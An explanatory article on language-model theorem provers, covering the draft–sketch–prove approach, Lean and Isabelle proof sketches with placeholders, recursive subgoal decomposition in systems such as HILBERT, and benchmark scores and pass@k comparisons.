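# Informal proof sketches and formally checked subgoals in AI theorem proving

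## What is a proof sketch, and what does a proof assistant check?

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Since 2022, researchers have built many such programs around large language models, and a good number follow the same steps. A model first writes a proof, or a plan for one, in ordinary mathematical language. A model then turns this text into a skeleton in a formal language, where the main steps are stated without proof, and the prover tries to prove them one at a time. A separate program checks the finished proof. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) describes this design.

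### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof, the kind mathematicians write in papers and textbooks, uses sentences and formulae and leaves routine steps to the reader. A formal proof is written in a language with exact rules, much like a programming language, and every step must follow by those rules, including steps a human author would omit as trivial. Formal proofs are therefore long and tedious to write, but a computer can check them.

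Informal proofs have to be checked by people, who are slow and can miss errors. The standard example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The referees spent four years on it and would then say only that they were "99% certain", and a formal verification took about another decade (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026, *LEAP*).

Competition proofs are far shorter, but graders disagree about them too. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges to mark over 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. If every judge errs independently at the same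 rate p, then (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, so p is about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 contained an admission that the model could not solve the problem, so the judges usually had to find the errors without such a warning.

### The kernel and the tools around it

A proof assistant is software that lets a user state theorems formally and checks proofs of them. Three common ones in this field are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and most AI provers now use it.

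The core of a proof assistant is the kernel, a small program that checks proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check that they are correct. Lean and Rocq check proofs using types, the labels that programming languages use to tell a number from a piece of text. A theorem statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression (a "proof term") of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel computes the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

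Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. Users write tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece, according to the Rocq manual. The Lean tactic `ring`, for example, proves identities between polynomials. A tactic can be a large, complicated program with bugs, but this does little harm because the kernel rejects a faulty term whatever produced it. *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small and separate so that users can verify a proof without trusting the code that helped write it. The same protection applies to proofs from a language model. If the model hallucinates nine proofs out of ten, the kernel still accepts only the correct one. However, the Lean manual notes that the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to what people intended it to mean.

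Formal proofs also draw on libraries. Mathlib, the main one for mathematics in Lean, is a large collection of definitions and proved theorems that a new proof can cite by name. The names must be exact, and models often get them wrong. Partly for this reason, *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) gave its prover a search engine over Mathlib.

Some proof assistants have strong, older forms of automation that don't use language models. Sledgehammer, a tool in Isabelle, sends the current goal and some relevant library facts to external theorem provers, which search for a proof by symbolic methods. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer rebuilds the proof in a form that Isabelle can check. Jiang and colleagues ran it in 2022 with five external provers and a limit of 120 seconds, and on its own it proved 10.4% of a test set of high-school competition problems. Tools of this kind work well for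 filling small gaps in a proof but do poorly on problems that need a plan.

### A sketch in Lean

Take the claim that n² + n is even for every natural number n. An informal proof needs two sentences. The expression factors as n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive numbers. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is even. In Lean, the skeleton of this argument looks as follows:

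```lean
theorem even_sq_add (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h1 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rw [h1]; exact h2
```

The first line states the theorem. Each `have` line states and names an intermediate claim. The last line derives the theorem from the two claims by rewriting the goal with `h1`, which leaves a goal that is exactly `h2`. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a page of the library's manual, describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder that lets a user leave parts of a proof incomplete while the skeleton stays syntactically correct.

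Lean accepts this text but warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. The placeholder relies on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which "can be used to prove anything" (Lean's *Axioms*). Lean tracks the axioms behind every proof, so the command `#print axioms even_sq_add` would list `sorryAx`. The same command would also list it for any later theorem that relied on this one, even indirectly. Isabelle also has `sorry`, along with `oops`, a keyword that abandons a proof. Jiang and colleagues counted a proof as valid only if it contained neither.

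At this stage, Lean has checked that the two claims, if true, give the theorem. If h2 were only the claim that n is even, the last line would fail and Lean would print an error. But if h1 and h2 both had n + 2 in place of n + 1, Lean would accept the text with the same warning, although h1 would then be false (at n = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 3). To finish the correct version and remove the warning, a prover replaces the first `sorry` with `ring` and the second with a citation of the Mathlib theorem `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`.

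Each unproved claim in such a skeleton is a subgoal. In the example, the subgoals appear inside the proof. Varambally and colleagues start the same way, then copy each subgoal into a separate theorem. Kung and colleagues write the subgoals as separate lemmas from the start and allow placeholders only in those lemmas.

Researchers use the word "sketch" inconsistently. Varambally and colleagues use it for Lean code. Kung and colleagues do too, but they also call a piece of ordinary mathematical prose an "informal proof sketch". It is safer to give the two texts different names, because a machine has checked something about the Lean code but nothing about the prose. The *draft* is the proof or plan in ordinary mathematical language, and the *sketch* is the formal skeleton with placeholders.

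Lean prints the same warning for a promising sketch and a hopeless one, so some provers add a learned model to evaluate sketches. A process reward model is a learned model that scores the steps of reasoning instead of only the final result. It could score each subgoal in a sketch before the prover tries to prove any of them.

### Benchmarks and pass@k

Researchers compare provers on fixed sets of formal problem statements, and five such sets recur.

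- miniF2F has 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions, half of them reserved for testing.
- PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America; Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, released it with 640 theorems, of which the provers of the day solved a handful, and the *PutnamBench* website now lists 672 in Lean.
- Putnam 2025 is the set of twelve problems from that year's competition, in which the median contestant scored 2 points out of 120.
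- Lean-IMO-Bench, from Kung and colleagues, has 60 olympiad-style problems that experts put into Lean by hand, 30 in a Basic set and 30 in an Advanced one.
- FATE is a series of Lean problem sets in abstract and commutative algebra that goes up to graduate level and beyond.

Kung and colleagues already call miniF2F and PutnamBench saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly everything in them.

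Researchers usually report scores as pass@k, the share of problems solved when a system has k independent attempts at each. If a model solves a given problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, this is 1% at k = 1, about 28% at k = 32 and practically certain at k = 1,024. Repeated attempts are legitimate in formal proof because the proof assistant can identify a correct one, but a score is hard to interpret without its k. In 2026, Kung and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, 128 times on each problem in the Basic set of Lean-IMO-Bench. On average, 4.6% of attempts succeeded, while pass@128 was 20.0%. In the miniF2F results that Varambally and colleagues collected in 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a prover model (a language model trained specially to write formal proofs), scores 74.6%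 at pass@4 and 92.2% at pass@8192.

Even two scores with the same k may not be comparable. Jason Rute described how the meaning of pass@k changed in a reply to Xue (2026), *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. The term came from code generation, where one attempt was one output of one model. Researchers then applied it to search programs and agents, where a single attempt may contain thousands of model calls. Some now write pass@64*1000 for 64 runs of up to 1,000 calls each, while others count only the runs. Rute's example was two provers, HILBERT (the system of Varambally and colleagues) and Aleph, which work in similar ways and are similarly expensive but have vastly different values of k on the PutnamBench leaderboard.

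The published budgets support his point. HILBERT's best configuration made up to 11,300 model calls on a single miniF2F problem. The company page for Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) counts one launch per problem in each run, but a successful proof took 2,538 calls to Lean on average and 37,061 at most. The number of problems in PutnamBench has also changed over time, so the comparison table in *Hilbert* has scores out of 644 in one row and out of 660 in another. Dollars or tokens spent would be a fairer basis for comparison, though only the newer results tend to report them.

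### The gap of 2025

Although only the formal proof counts, an informal draft is useful because general-purpose models have been much more successful at writing informal proofs than prover models have been at writing formal ones. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues asked general-purpose models for informal proofs of 114 PutnamBench problems, and judges accepted almost 83% of those by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Varambally and colleagues compared this with 13% for the best publicly available prover model, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which had formally proved 86 of 644 problems with 184 attempts at each and a procedure for correcting its own errors.

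The two numbers measure slightly different things, since the informal figure comes from human grading of a subset of the benchmark and the formal figure from kernel checks on the whole benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues put the formal figure at "less than 19%". They also mention that a private system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50%, but they decline to compare it with their informal results because it worked as an agent and their models did not. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the informal models the answer when a problem asked for a number or a formula, because the formal statement contains it too. Even so, a wide gap remains between what models could prove informally and what openly available provers could prove in Lean.

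Varambally and colleagues attribute the gap to complementary weaknesses in general-purpose models and prover models. General-purpose models can write sketches and short proofs in Lean, but they do badly at complete proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 49.1% of miniF2F with 16,384 attempts per problem, while Kimina-Prover-8B, a small prover model, proved 78.3% with 32. Prover models write correct Lean for a self-contained theorem, but they are unreliable when they have to use existing theorems or repair a mistake. With a sketch, the general-purpose model plans the argument and the prover model can prove the subgoals, if they are short enough.

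Within the year, the 13% no longer described the best systems. HILBERT, which works in this way, solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems (70.0%) in 2025. In August 2026 Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved all 672, at an average cost of about $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. This is the company's own claim, though it submitted the proofs to the PutnamBench team for verification. Models still struggle when they have to write the whole formal proof in one go. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of the twelve Putnam 2025 problems, and it solved none. The same model solved all twelve within two runs inside their prover LEAP, which has it write drafts and sketches and revise them using Lean's error messages.

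## How does Draft, Sketch, and Prove work, and what did its experiments show?

Before 2022, most language-model provers built a proof one step at a time. A small model, usually with fewer than a billion parameters, proposed the next tactic, and a search algorithm explored the possible continuations. These models learned from formal proofs, which were scarce. The largest collection, in Isabelle, was under 0.6 GB. Informal mathematics was plentiful, and large general-purpose models had trained on a lot of it. Jiang and colleagues tried to use this material in Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP), which calls a much larger model far less often and has it outline the whole proof at once.

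The idea of such an outline predates DSP. In 2003 Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Radboud University, proposed the "formal proof sketch", a text halfway between a bare theorem statement and a complete formal proof. He wanted formal mathematics to look more like ordinary mathematics. Wiedijk's *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* begins with a textbook proof that √2 is irrational and sets a formal sketch of the same argument beside it. Isabelle users often worked in a similar way, listing intermediate claims and then calling an automated tool on each. In DSP, a language model writes the list.

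### The three stages

DSP starts from a problem stated both informally and formally, together with a draft proof. For one set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues gathered a human-written draft for each problem in miniF2F, mostly from an existing dataset and a website of competition solutions, and wrote 68 of them themselves. In the other set, language models wrote 100 drafts for each problem. The models were Codex, OpenAI's model for code, and three versions of Minerva, Google's model for mathematical text, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A wrong draft can still lead to a good sketch. The researchers checked 50 successful Minerva drafts by hand and found that 21 were wrong.

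Codex then turns the draft into an Isabelle sketch. No large collection of matched informal and formal proofs existed for training a translator, so Jiang and colleagues used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern. They prepared 20 examples by hand, ten in algebra and ten in number theory. Each prompt contained three of these, drawn at random, followed by the new problem and its draft. In the examples, a comment quotes a sentence of the draft just before the Isabelle code for that sentence, so Codex also copies out a piece of the draft and then formalizes it. Codex always output its most probable continuation, so sketches of the same draft differed only because their prompts contained different examples.

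In the last stage, an automated prover tries to fill each gap in the sketch. It first tries 11 common tactics, such as `auto`, `simp` and `linarith`, for up to 10 seconds each, because Sledgehammer sometimes fails on a goal that a simple tactic would prove. If every tactic fails, it runs Sledgehammer. If any gap remains, the attempt fails.

### A worked inequality

One of the paper's examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes the square. It is enough to show that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1. Expanding a suitable square gives

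(a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².

A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0. Multiplying by 28 gives

28(a − 5/28)² = 28a² − 10a + 25/28,

which is therefore also at least 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the expression 28a² − 10a + 1 is larger still, and the result follows.

The sketch has the same steps. In the version below, `<gap>` marks each place where the automated prover must supply a proof, and the text between `(*` and `*)` is a comment taken from the draft.

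```isabelle
theorem
  fixes a :: real
  shows "10 * a ≤ 28 * a^2 + 1"
proof -
  (* it suffices to show 0 ≤ 28a^2 - 10a + 1 *)
  have c0: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 1"
  proof -
    (* complete the square *)
    have c1: "(a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - 10/28*a + (5/28)^2" <gap>
    have c2: "0 ≤ a^2 - 10/28*a + (5/28)^2" using c1 <gap>
    (* multiply by 28 and simplify *)
    have c3: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 28*((5/28)^2)" using c2 <gap>
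    have c4: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 28*((5/28)*(5/28))" using c3 <gap>
    have c5: "0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28" using c4 <gap>
    (* 25/28 < 1 *)
    show ?thesis using c5 <gap>
  qed
  show ?thesis <gap>
qed
```

Isabelle's `?thesis` stands for what the current block has to prove, which is c0 in the inner block and the theorem in the outer one. The seven gaps are all small. For c1 the prover has to expand a square, and for c2 it needs the fact that squares are not negative. Step c3 follows by multiplying by 28, c4 by writing the square of 5/28 as a product, and c5 by doing the arithmetic. The inner `show` then uses 25/28 < 1 to reach c0, and the outer one moves 10a to the other side.

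The sketch splits one step of the draft, "Multiply by 28 and simplify", into three claims, c3 to c5. Much of the work in writing a sketch is splitting steps like this, because each step has to be small enough for the automated prover to prove, not just for a person to follow.

### Results on miniF2F

Jiang and colleagues allowed 100 sketches per problem. Codex either sketched one human-written draft 100 times or sketched 100 model-written drafts once each. The table gives the share of problems solved in the test and validation halves of miniF2F.

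| Method (all in Isabelle, 2022) | Test | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Automated prover (11 tactics, then Sledgehammer) | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Thor | 29.9% | 28.3% |
| Thor with expert iteration | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| DSP, human drafts | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| DSP, Codex drafts | 35.3% | 40.6% |
| DSP, Minerva 8B drafts | 35.3% | 40.6% |
| DSP, Minerva 62B drafts | 37.7% | 43.9% |
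| DSP, Minerva 540B drafts | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Human drafts, no comments in the sketch | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| No drafts | 34.0% | 38.9% |
| Human drafts, no automated prover | 30.3% | 32.8% |

On the test set, sketches based on human drafts raised the automated prover's success rate from 20.9% to 39.3%, or from 51 problems to 96. Drafts by the largest Minerva model gave 38.9%, one problem fewer. The method therefore hardly depended on human proofs, at least for high-school problems.

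Thor, the strongest earlier approach in Isabelle, is a step-by-step prover that combines a small language model with Sledgehammer. With further training on automatically formalized problems, it solved 35.2% of the test set. DSP beat that result and became the best method in Isabelle, but HyperTree Proof Search, a prover trained for search in Lean, had already solved 41.0%. Jiang and colleagues do not consider that figure directly comparable, because the two proof assistants have different tactics and automation.

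Codex could not have memorized miniF2F's formal problems, because its training data predates June 2021 and the benchmark was not public then. Informal solutions to many competition problems were online, however, so the models could have seen those in training. For Minerva's drafts, Jiang and colleagues rely on Minerva's developers, who had looked for signs that memorization explained the model's abilities and found none.

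The last three rows of the table are ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. Removing the automated prover lowered the score the most, to 30.3%. In this version the prompt contained complete proofs instead of sketches, so Codex had to write every detail itself. This version solved 154 problems over both halves of the benchmark, while the full method solved 200 and needed only 7 sketches per problem to reach 154. The automated prover without sketches did even worse, so neither component could have produced the full method's result alone.

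The other two ablations are harder to interpret. Without the copied comments, DSP solved 36.5% of the test set. Without drafts it solved 34.0%, but this version also had no comments, because the comments come from the draft. On the whole benchmark of 488 problems, the version with a human proof in the prompt but no comments solved 181, and the version with neither solved 178. The version with neither did slightly better on the validation half. Such a small difference may be due to chance. Still, the draft seems to have helped mainly when Codex copied it into the sketch piece by piece, and much less when it was only in the prompt.

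Weak drafts also helped little. With drafts from either Codex or the smallest Minerva model, the method solved 185 problems, only seven more than with no drafts. With drafts from either of the larger Minerva models, 62B and 540B, it solved 199. Because the 540B model is better at mathematics than the 62B model but its drafts led to no more solved problems, Jiang and colleagues suspected that sketching and proving had become the bottleneck.

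### More drafts or more sketches?

DSP stopped finding new proofs after about 70 sketches per problem with human drafts, but with Minerva's drafts the number of solved problems was still growing at 100. Jiang and colleagues therefore doubled the number of sketches to 200 per problem, taking 200 of each human draft and two of each of the 100 Minerva 540B drafts. The Minerva drafts moved ahead after about 130 sketches and finished with 209 solved problems, against 203 for the human drafts. Their lead was five problems on the validation half (111 against 106) and one on the test half (98 against 97).

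The researchers also varied the split between drafts and sketches, with at most 100 sketches per problem. Many drafts with one sketch each worked best. A second sketch of the same draft usually repeats its plan, whereas a new draft may contain an argument that is easier to formalize. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for logic puzzles. It samples varied plans in ordinary language, then deterministically writes one program for each plan.

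The first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, from 1959, illustrates why variety helps. It asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The human draft writes (x, y) for the greatest common divisor of x and y, and its whole argument is one line:

(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 1) = 1.

This is correct and easy for a mathematician to follow. In Isabelle, though, (x, y) is an ordered pair. Codex copied the notation in one of its sketches and so claimed that two different pairs were equal, which is false for every n, and no prover could close the gap. Minerva's draft wrote out the divisions instead:

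21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1,
14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1.

The sketch included these equations unchanged, and `auto` proved both. The step from the equations to the greatest common divisor was harder, but Sledgehammer found a proof that cites ten facts the language model had not supplied. DSP solved this problem with a Minerva draft but never with the human-written draft.

The drafts also determine the structure of the formal proof. To show that a² leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, Minerva's draft treated even and odd a separately, and its sketch has the same two cases. The human draft listed the four possible remainders of a, and its sketch lists them too. Both sketches led to complete proofs.

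### LEGO-Prover and the reuse of lemmas

DSP treats each problem separately, so a useful lemma it proves while working on one theorem is not available for the next. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2023) keeps the three stages and adds a library of proved lemmas that grows as the system works.

Their system, built on ChatGPT, first rewrites the draft into steps closer to the structure of an Isabelle proof. It also proposes formal statements of lemmas that might help and searches the library for similar ones. ChatGPT then writes a complete Isabelle file, with lemmas ahead of the main theorem, and can copy or adapt what the search returned. When a proof step fails, the system tries the same 11 tactics and Sledgehammer that DSP used. Every lemma Isabelle accepts goes into the library. Meanwhile, a second process (the "evolver") generalizes stored lemmas and tries to prove the lemmas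 the first process proposed but could not find.

With 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the miniF2F test set using human drafts and 45.5% using drafts by GPT-4. Both scores are well above DSP's, but ChatGPT had replaced Codex, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the library. A contemporary method that also used ChatGPT, but without such a library, had reached 45.5%. The fairest test of the library is an ablation on the validation set with 50 attempts per problem, where the system solved 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it, a gain of eight problems.

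The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, most of them from the evolver, but few were ever used. A retrieved lemma helped with 24% of the 135 validation problems that the system solved with human drafts. In about half of those cases, or roughly 16 problems, the proof contains the lemma itself. In the others, ChatGPT wrote a new lemma modelled on the retrieved one. Wang and colleagues explain that many miniF2F problems are easy enough to solve without any lemma. The evolver could also see the formal statements of the benchmark's problems, so the lemmas it wrote were not entirely general. In the paper's example of direct reuse, the retrieved lemma, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for positive x, is the same inequality that the draft is meant to prove.

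### DSP+ and stronger models

As most of the field moved to Lean, two teams rebuilt DSP in Lean 4 with newer models. They solved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, less than the original solved in Isabelle. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, attribute the drop to Lean's general search tactic, `aesop`, which is weaker than Sledgehammer. The 2022 ablation supports this explanation, since DSP's performance fell most when its automated prover was removed.

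Their own version, DSP+, has the same three stages and needs no new training. It assigns a different openly available model to each stage.

- QwQ-32B, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), reads the formal statement and writes the draft. DSP+ discards the long working and passes on only a short list of steps.
- DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, writes the sketch. For each subgoal it also names the earlier claims that the proof should need, because a long list of irrelevant hypotheses confuses the search.
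- BFS-Prover-7B, a small prover model that proposes one tactic at a time, works inside `aesop` to fill the gaps.

DSP+ also repairs sketches with faulty lines. If a subgoal's statement is malformed, a simple program comments it out, along with everything that depends on it. If only a line of a subgoal's proof fails, the program replaces it with `sorry` and leaves the proof to the search. On average, the program kept 84% of the lines in DeepSeek-V3's sketches, and at least half of the sketches needed no repair. Accuracy fell markedly when Cao and colleagues removed either this repair or the hints about hypotheses.

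In June 2025, DSP+ solved 52.5% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt per problem, 74.2% with 128 attempts, and 79.5% with 1,024. An attempt is one pass through all three stages. With the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generating the drafts, DSP+ solved 80.7% with 1,024 attempts. In a run with 32 attempts per problem, each attempt called BFS-Prover about 1,500 times on average.

Kimina-Prover-Preview-72B, a prover model with extensive specialized training, had needed 8,192 attempts to reach the same 80.7%. Multiplying tokens per attempt by the number of attempts gives about 17 million tokens per problem for DSP+ and 82 million for Kimina, although about a quarter of the DSP+ tokens came from much larger models. DSP+ did not match the best prover model of the time, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which solved 86.6% with 1,024 attempts.

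The most informative ablation replaced BFS-Prover with a fixed list of common tactics, similar to the one in the original DSP. At 128 attempts, the score fell from 74.2% to 47.5%. Removing the draft lowered the score relatively little, because DeepSeek-V3 could plan and sketch in one step. Human proofs no longer improved the results. In 2022, a human draft had been slightly better than a model's at the standard budget, but by 2025 reasoning models wrote drafts at least as useful on problems of this level.

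Some failures of DSP+ came from steps that only look trivial. Cao and colleagues give as examples π > 3.1415 and the claim that the positive divisors of 81 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. A draft includes such facts without explanation, and the sketch leaves them as gaps that the search may not be able to prove.

HILBERT, a system by Varambally and colleagues, has since surpassed all these miniF2F scores. Before the end of 2025 it had reached 99.2% on the test set, against 39.3% for DSP three years earlier. DSP's approach had shown its limits on harder problems well before that, when DSP+ solved only 24 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench with 128 attempts at each. Varambally and colleagues attribute the limits of DSP and LEGO-Prover to their rule-based automated provers. DSP+ replaced these with a learned model, but like its predecessors it split each theorem only once, so an attempt failed if any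 subgoal was still too hard. HILBERT splits such subgoals again.

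## How does a prover break a theorem into subgoals and put the proof back together?

Recursive provers such as HILBERT can keep splitting hard subgoals to any depth without making the final proof less reliable.

If a sketch of a theorem T with subgoals L₁ to Lₙ compiles, it is already a complete proof that the subgoals together imply T. In Lean, this proof is a function that takes proofs of the subgoals and returns a proof of T, so a prover that has proved every subgoal can apply the function to prove T. The same holds when a subgoal is split into subgoals of its own. A later subgoal may use an earlier one as a hypothesis, but the prover can still work on both at once, because the later proof needs only the earlier subgoal's statement.

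The `sorry` placeholders must appear only in the subgoals, and LEAP, the prover by Kung and colleagues, enforces this rule. If the line that derives T from the subgoals also contained `sorry`, proving every subgoal would not prove T.

The implication also runs only from the subgoals to the theorem. T can be true even if L₂ is false, so a false subgoal invalidates the sketch without disproving the theorem.

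Lean does not check that the subgoals are easier than T, either. Every theorem follows from itself, so a sketch whose only subgoal is T compiles. *GÖDEL'S POETRY* (Davis, 2025) includes a similar sketch, written by GPT-5, for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Two of its five subgoals are the same trivial statement, that some number equals the product of the primes up to n. Two more contain Euclid's argument that the product plus one has a prime divisor and that this divisor is greater than n. The last is the theorem itself, and the sketch's final line cites it, so Lean would accept the sketch without the other four. The prover still has to connect Euclid's argument to the conclusion when it proves the last subgoal.

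### The arithmetic of splitting

Splitting helps because a prover can keep each partial success. Suppose a proof has five steps, and a model gets each step right with probability 0.5. It writes the whole proof correctly with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32. In 20 attempts, its chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

If the steps are separate subgoals, the same 20 attempts allow four per step. The model proves any one step with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 15/16, and all five with probability

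(15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.72.

Each of these attempts is also a fifth as long. With ten steps and 40 attempts, the chance of completing the proof is about 0.04 when the model attempts it whole and 0.52 when it attempts the steps separately. A model that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 2ⁿ attempts on average for a whole proof of n steps, but 2n for separate steps. For n = 10, the averages are 1,024 and 20.

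The calculation assumes that the decomposition is correct. If only a share q of sketches have subgoals that are all true and within the model's reach, the chance of success with five steps falls to 0.72q. This is less than 0.47 when q is below about 65%, so a prover with a poor planner would do better to attempt the whole proof at once. A much less reliable planner can be good enough for longer proofs. With ten steps, splitting is better as long as q is above about 7%.

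It also assumes that steps and attempts are independent, and they seldom are. A model that fails at a step often fails again for the same reason. In the worst case, the model proves a given step either every time or never. If it can prove half of all steps, the average success rate is still 0.5, but the chance of proving all five steps is 1/32 with either method, however many attempts it makes. A step the model can't prove has to be split further or avoided with a different plan.

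Finally, Lean has to check each attempt at a step separately. If it could check only complete proofs, a prover with four candidate proofs for each of five steps would have to search 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations for one that works.

### How HILBERT does it

POETRY (2024), a prover for Isabelle, split theorems recursively before HILBERT, by Varambally and colleagues, did. It wrote a proof sketch at one level, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each intermediate claim, and then did the same for each claim. According to Davis, the longest proofs it found grew from 10 steps to 26 as a result, and its miniF2F score improved by 5.1%. POETRY used one model for everything, whereas HILBERT combines a general-purpose model with a prover model.

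HILBERT starts from a formal statement. The prover model writes four candidate proofs, and if Lean accepts one, the theorem is proved. Otherwise, HILBERT splits the theorem as follows.

1. The general-purpose model writes five search queries. For each, a search engine returns the five Mathlib theorems whose descriptions are closest in meaning, and the model keeps the relevant ones.
2. With these theorems at hand, the model writes a detailed draft.
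3. It turns the draft into a Lean sketch and uses Lean's error messages to correct it. HILBERT allows up to four sketches per theorem.
4. The model copies each subgoal into a separate theorem, along with the hypotheses it needs. HILBERT counts the `have` lines in the sketch to make sure that none is missing.
5. The model replaces each placeholder in the sketch with a call to the matching theorem, and Lean checks the whole file.
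6. The prover model makes four attempts at each subgoal.
7. If all four fail, the general-purpose model judges whether the subgoal is true, well stated and provable. If not, HILBERT goes back to the sketch with the model's objections.
8. If the subgoal passes, the general-purpose model tries to write a short proof itself, with up to six rounds of correction, and can start over up to six times. HILBERT stops a try when a faulty proof exceeds 30 lines, since a proof of that length suggests that the subgoal needs another split.
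9. HILBERT splits whatever is still unproved in the same way, down to five levels. If a subgoal remains open after that, it makes a new decomposition of the theorem.

After steps 4 and 5, the sketch for n² + n from the beginning would look like this:

```lean
theorem step1 (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
theorem step2 (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry

theorem even_sq_add (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
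  have h1 : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := step1 n
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := step2 n
  rw [h1]; exact h2
```

The main theorem no longer contains a placeholder. The prover can work on `step1` and `step2` separately, and when both have proofs, HILBERT joins the pieces into one file.

A program could do the copying in step 4, but Varambally and colleagues found a language model more reliable than parsing the source text or reading the subgoals from Lean's internal record of the proof. The model can also drop hypotheses that a subgoal does not need, though it sometimes drops one that is needed. For example, n − 1 + 1 = n is true for every natural number n ≥ 1, but it is false in Lean for n = 0, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 and the left side is then 1. If the extracted theorem lacks the hypothesis n ≥ 1, the reassembled file still compiles, since the theorem is stronger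 than the sketch needs, but no prover can prove the theorem. Missing hypotheses and errors caused by this behaviour of subtraction are among the common faults that the model detects in step 7.

The check in step 7 comes after the first proof attempts because running the prover model takes less compute, and a successful proof shows that the subgoal is true. Many subgoals therefore never reach the check.

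### What HILBERT's results depend on

In 2025, HILBERT solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (99.2%) and 70.0% of PutnamBench, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as its general-purpose model and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B as its prover model. The hardest miniF2F problem took 22.8 million tokens, far more than most models can process at once. HILBERT can use that many because each call handles only a small part of the proof.

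HILBERT's results also depend on which model does the planning. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, HILBERT still solved 90.8% of miniF2F but only 88 PutnamBench problems. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had solved 86 on its own, on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, so the recursive procedure added almost nothing on hard problems with the weaker planner. The choice of prover model mattered less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, HILBERT solved 98.4% of miniF2F.

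Varambally and colleagues also varied the maximum depth of recursion on miniF2F. The score was 75% with no decomposition, about 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. Going from two levels to the full five solved only two more problems. The 75% baseline exaggerates the benefit of decomposition because the prover model had only four attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the same model had reached 92.2% without decomposition. Without the short proofs in step 8, HILBERT needed more levels to reach similar scores. Because two levels were enough for nearly every miniF2F problem, the experiment shows little about how much deep recursion would help on harder problems.

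Removing the search of Mathlib lowered the score from 99.2% to 97.9%, a loss of three problems. On problems that needed decomposition, the general-purpose model then made 862 calls on average, up from 548, and used 4.0 million tokens, up from 2.3 million. Varambally and colleagues explain that the search prevents errors in theorem names and also finds theorems that shorten proofs. With the smaller prover model, the search reduced calls to the general-purpose model only from 426 to 420, but it still raised the score by 1.3 points.

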